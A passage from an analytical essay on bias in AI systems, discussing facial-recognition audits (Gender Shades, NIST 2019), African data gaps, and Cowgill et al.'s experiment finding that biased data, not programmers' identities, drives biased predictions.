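| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
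| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Error rates were highest for darker-skinned women. Face++ made slightly fewer mistakes on darker men than on any other group, although *Democratising the Digital Economy*, a South African policy brief from Democracy Works, attributes the highest error rates to both dark-skinned men and dark-skinned women. A test that compared only darker with lighter faces, or only women with men, would have understated the error rate for darker women.

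All three companies improved their systems within months. Raji and Buolamwini also tested systems from two companies that the first study had left out, and these still did badly on darker women, with error rates of 31.4% for Amazon and 22.5% for Kairos. Being named in public seems to have pushed companies to fix the fault. The three companies' workforces can hardly have changed much in that time. Microsoft said that it had expanded its training data.

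In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a much larger audit, of 189 algorithms that judge whether two photographs show the same person. Many of them wrongly matched different people far more often when the faces were West African, East African or East Asian than when they were Eastern European. Several algorithms from China, however, made few false matches on East Asian faces. This is some evidence that where a system is developed matters. But Chinese developers probably train on more East Asian faces, so the audit cannot separate the effect of who builds a system from that of its training data.

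These results are too old to describe the systems on sale in 2026, and more recent work has looked at different problems. Applied Microbiology International (2025) reports that Tito Osadebey of Keele University built a dataset of Nigerian food images and tried to train several models on it, because AI systems often fail to recognise African dishes. His work and the *Afri-MCQA* questions on African culture both concern how accurately models handle African subjects. A model's accuracy on such tasks does not show whether it would treat an African loan applicant fairly.

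CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, deals more directly with how people are treated (CIPIT, 2026). It traces how gaps in data about African women could lead to errors in credit, public services and digital identity. Some gaps arise because fewer women are online, and others arise during labelling, when people choose the categories and decide what belongs in each. This account of how bias could enter AI systems is plausible, but CIPIT does not measure how often that happens.

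### Who notices a failure

Buolamwini's experience with the mask is a good example of someone noticing a fault because it affected her, but one case does not show that diverse teams find more faults on average. Pollicy (2022), a Ugandan organisation that studied African women working in AI, assumes but does not test that a lack of diversity among researchers makes bias harder to combat.

A good test can partly replace personal experience. Once *Gender Shades* had set out the groups, any engineer could run the comparison, whatever their sex or skin colour. But someone has to think of the groups first, and a team in California might well test for skin type now but not think to check whether a speech system understands a market trader who mixes Twi and English. According to GSMA's report, the skills for evaluating AI are underdeveloped in Africa, so training more women as evaluators might do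 more to catch failures than hiring the same number to write code.

### Biased programmers or biased data?

Bo Cowgill and colleagues (2020) tested the claim about less biased systems in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* They had about 400 AI engineers write algorithms to predict people's performance in mathematics. The researchers randomly varied which engineers got better training data, reminders about bias, technical advice or different incentives. They then ran the algorithms on about 20,000 people whose real scores they knew, which produced 8.2 million predictions. They also altered details in the inputs to see whether the predictions changed.

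Biased training data caused most of the biased predictions. Better data improved predictions directly, but about a third of the benefit came from engineers working harder and responding more to incentives when they had it. The researchers found no evidence that code was less biased when written by women, members of minorities, or engineers who showed less bias in a psychological test of how people associate gender with careers.

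Diversity did improve accuracy. Engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar mistakes, so averaging predictions from engineers in different groups cancelled out more of the error. If two engineers' errors each have variance *v* and their correlation is *r*, the variance of their average is *v*(1 + *r*)/2. Averaging therefore removes 10% of the variance when the correlation is 0.8 and 30% when it is 0.4 (both correlations are invented). To get this benefit, a company has to build several models and combine their predictions, rather than have a diverse team build one model.

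The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that a programmer's identity carries over directly into the code, but weaker evidence about diversity in general. Four hundred engineers split into groups may be too few to reveal a small difference, and the researchers had already chosen the problem and the data. In a real company, people argue about what to build, whose data to pay for and when a product is good enough to sell. The European think tank interface accepts that hiring more women will not automatically fix biased datasets, but expects it to create pressure for more representative ones. The experiment could not test that because its engineers did not collect data.

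The claim that "who builds AI determines whom it serves" is too strong if the builders are the people who write the code. It is more believable if they are the people who set the budget and choose the data, though that still needs testing. Mobile money, Gordon's best example of technology that serves women, also counts against the claim about programmers. She credits it with transforming women's businesses, and nothing in her account depends on women having built it.
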